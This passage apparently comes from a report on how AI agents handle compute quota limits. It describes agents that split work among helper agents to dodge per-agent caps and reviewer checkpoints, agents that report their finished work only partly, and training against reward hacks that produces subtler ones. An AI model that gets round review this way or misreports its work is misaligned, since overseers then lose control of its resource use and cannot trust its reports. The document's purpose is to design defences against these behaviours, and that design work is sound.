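The simplest improvement is to make honest requests easy. The agent should be able to send one with a single tool call, keep working while it waits, and return to its old cap after a refusal without further penalty. Its instructions should state that asking is acceptable and that an unfinished job is better than a workaround.

Some models will still not request help. For Qwen3-Coder 30B, Chen and colleagues added software that detected when the agent was stuck, reminded it to consider what it could still do, and gave it a partly completed form. Calls for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs. In this test, calls led to the obstacle being cleared, and the share of tasks repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The company's software could do the same after a limit hit. It should also prompt the agent to report what it has finished and checked, because 35.7%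 of the reports in the main experiment described this only partly.

Developers should avoid penalising agents for requests they needed to make. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes training that rewards good questions step by step and keeps the model from learning never to ask. A model trained only on database tasks also became better at asking questions in software engineering, and vice versa. Developers may therefore be able to improve how agents handle quota requests without including such requests in the training data. Lin and colleagues found that training can also make agents more aware of their budgets, which should help in cases where the problem is only poor judgement.

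Most companies rent their models and have no say in this training, but they can create the same pressure in other ways. A dashboard that ranks agents by how few requests they send rewards them for not asking, especially if engineers use it to decide which prompts to keep. An agent with long-term memory may also carry a note such as "requests for more than 128 processors fail" from one job to the next. Someone should check these memories periodically and remove such notes, unless they record an actual company rule.

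Some of the tests should stay out of training. Gomez cites research in which training models against easy reward hacks led them to develop subtler ones. If a developer rewarded agents for leaving no cluster just below 64 processors, the cluster might disappear while the splitting continued. The company could let developers train on whether agents ask for more quota when a job plainly needs it, and reserve the owner totals and the threshold experiment for checking the result. It can tell agents that such checks exist without giving the details, much as Google withholds its full criteria for quota increases.

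Even with easy requests and good training, asking is less attractive than a workaround that always succeeds. In the model, the reviewer refuses one request in five, so even a request with no delay and no penalty for refusal is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, while a risk-free workaround is worth the full 10. Approving every request would remove the difference but defeat the purpose of the checkpoint, so the company has to make the workaround fail.

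To keep agents from bypassing review by splitting work among helpers, an organization can limit each owner's total usage as well as each agent's, using software that the agents can't change. Suppose agent C's owner has a limit of 256 processors and no other jobs running. Agent C and three helpers can then run on 64 each. When agent C tries to start a fourth helper, the software denies the extra processors and opens a request for a reviewer, with the task and combined usage filled in.
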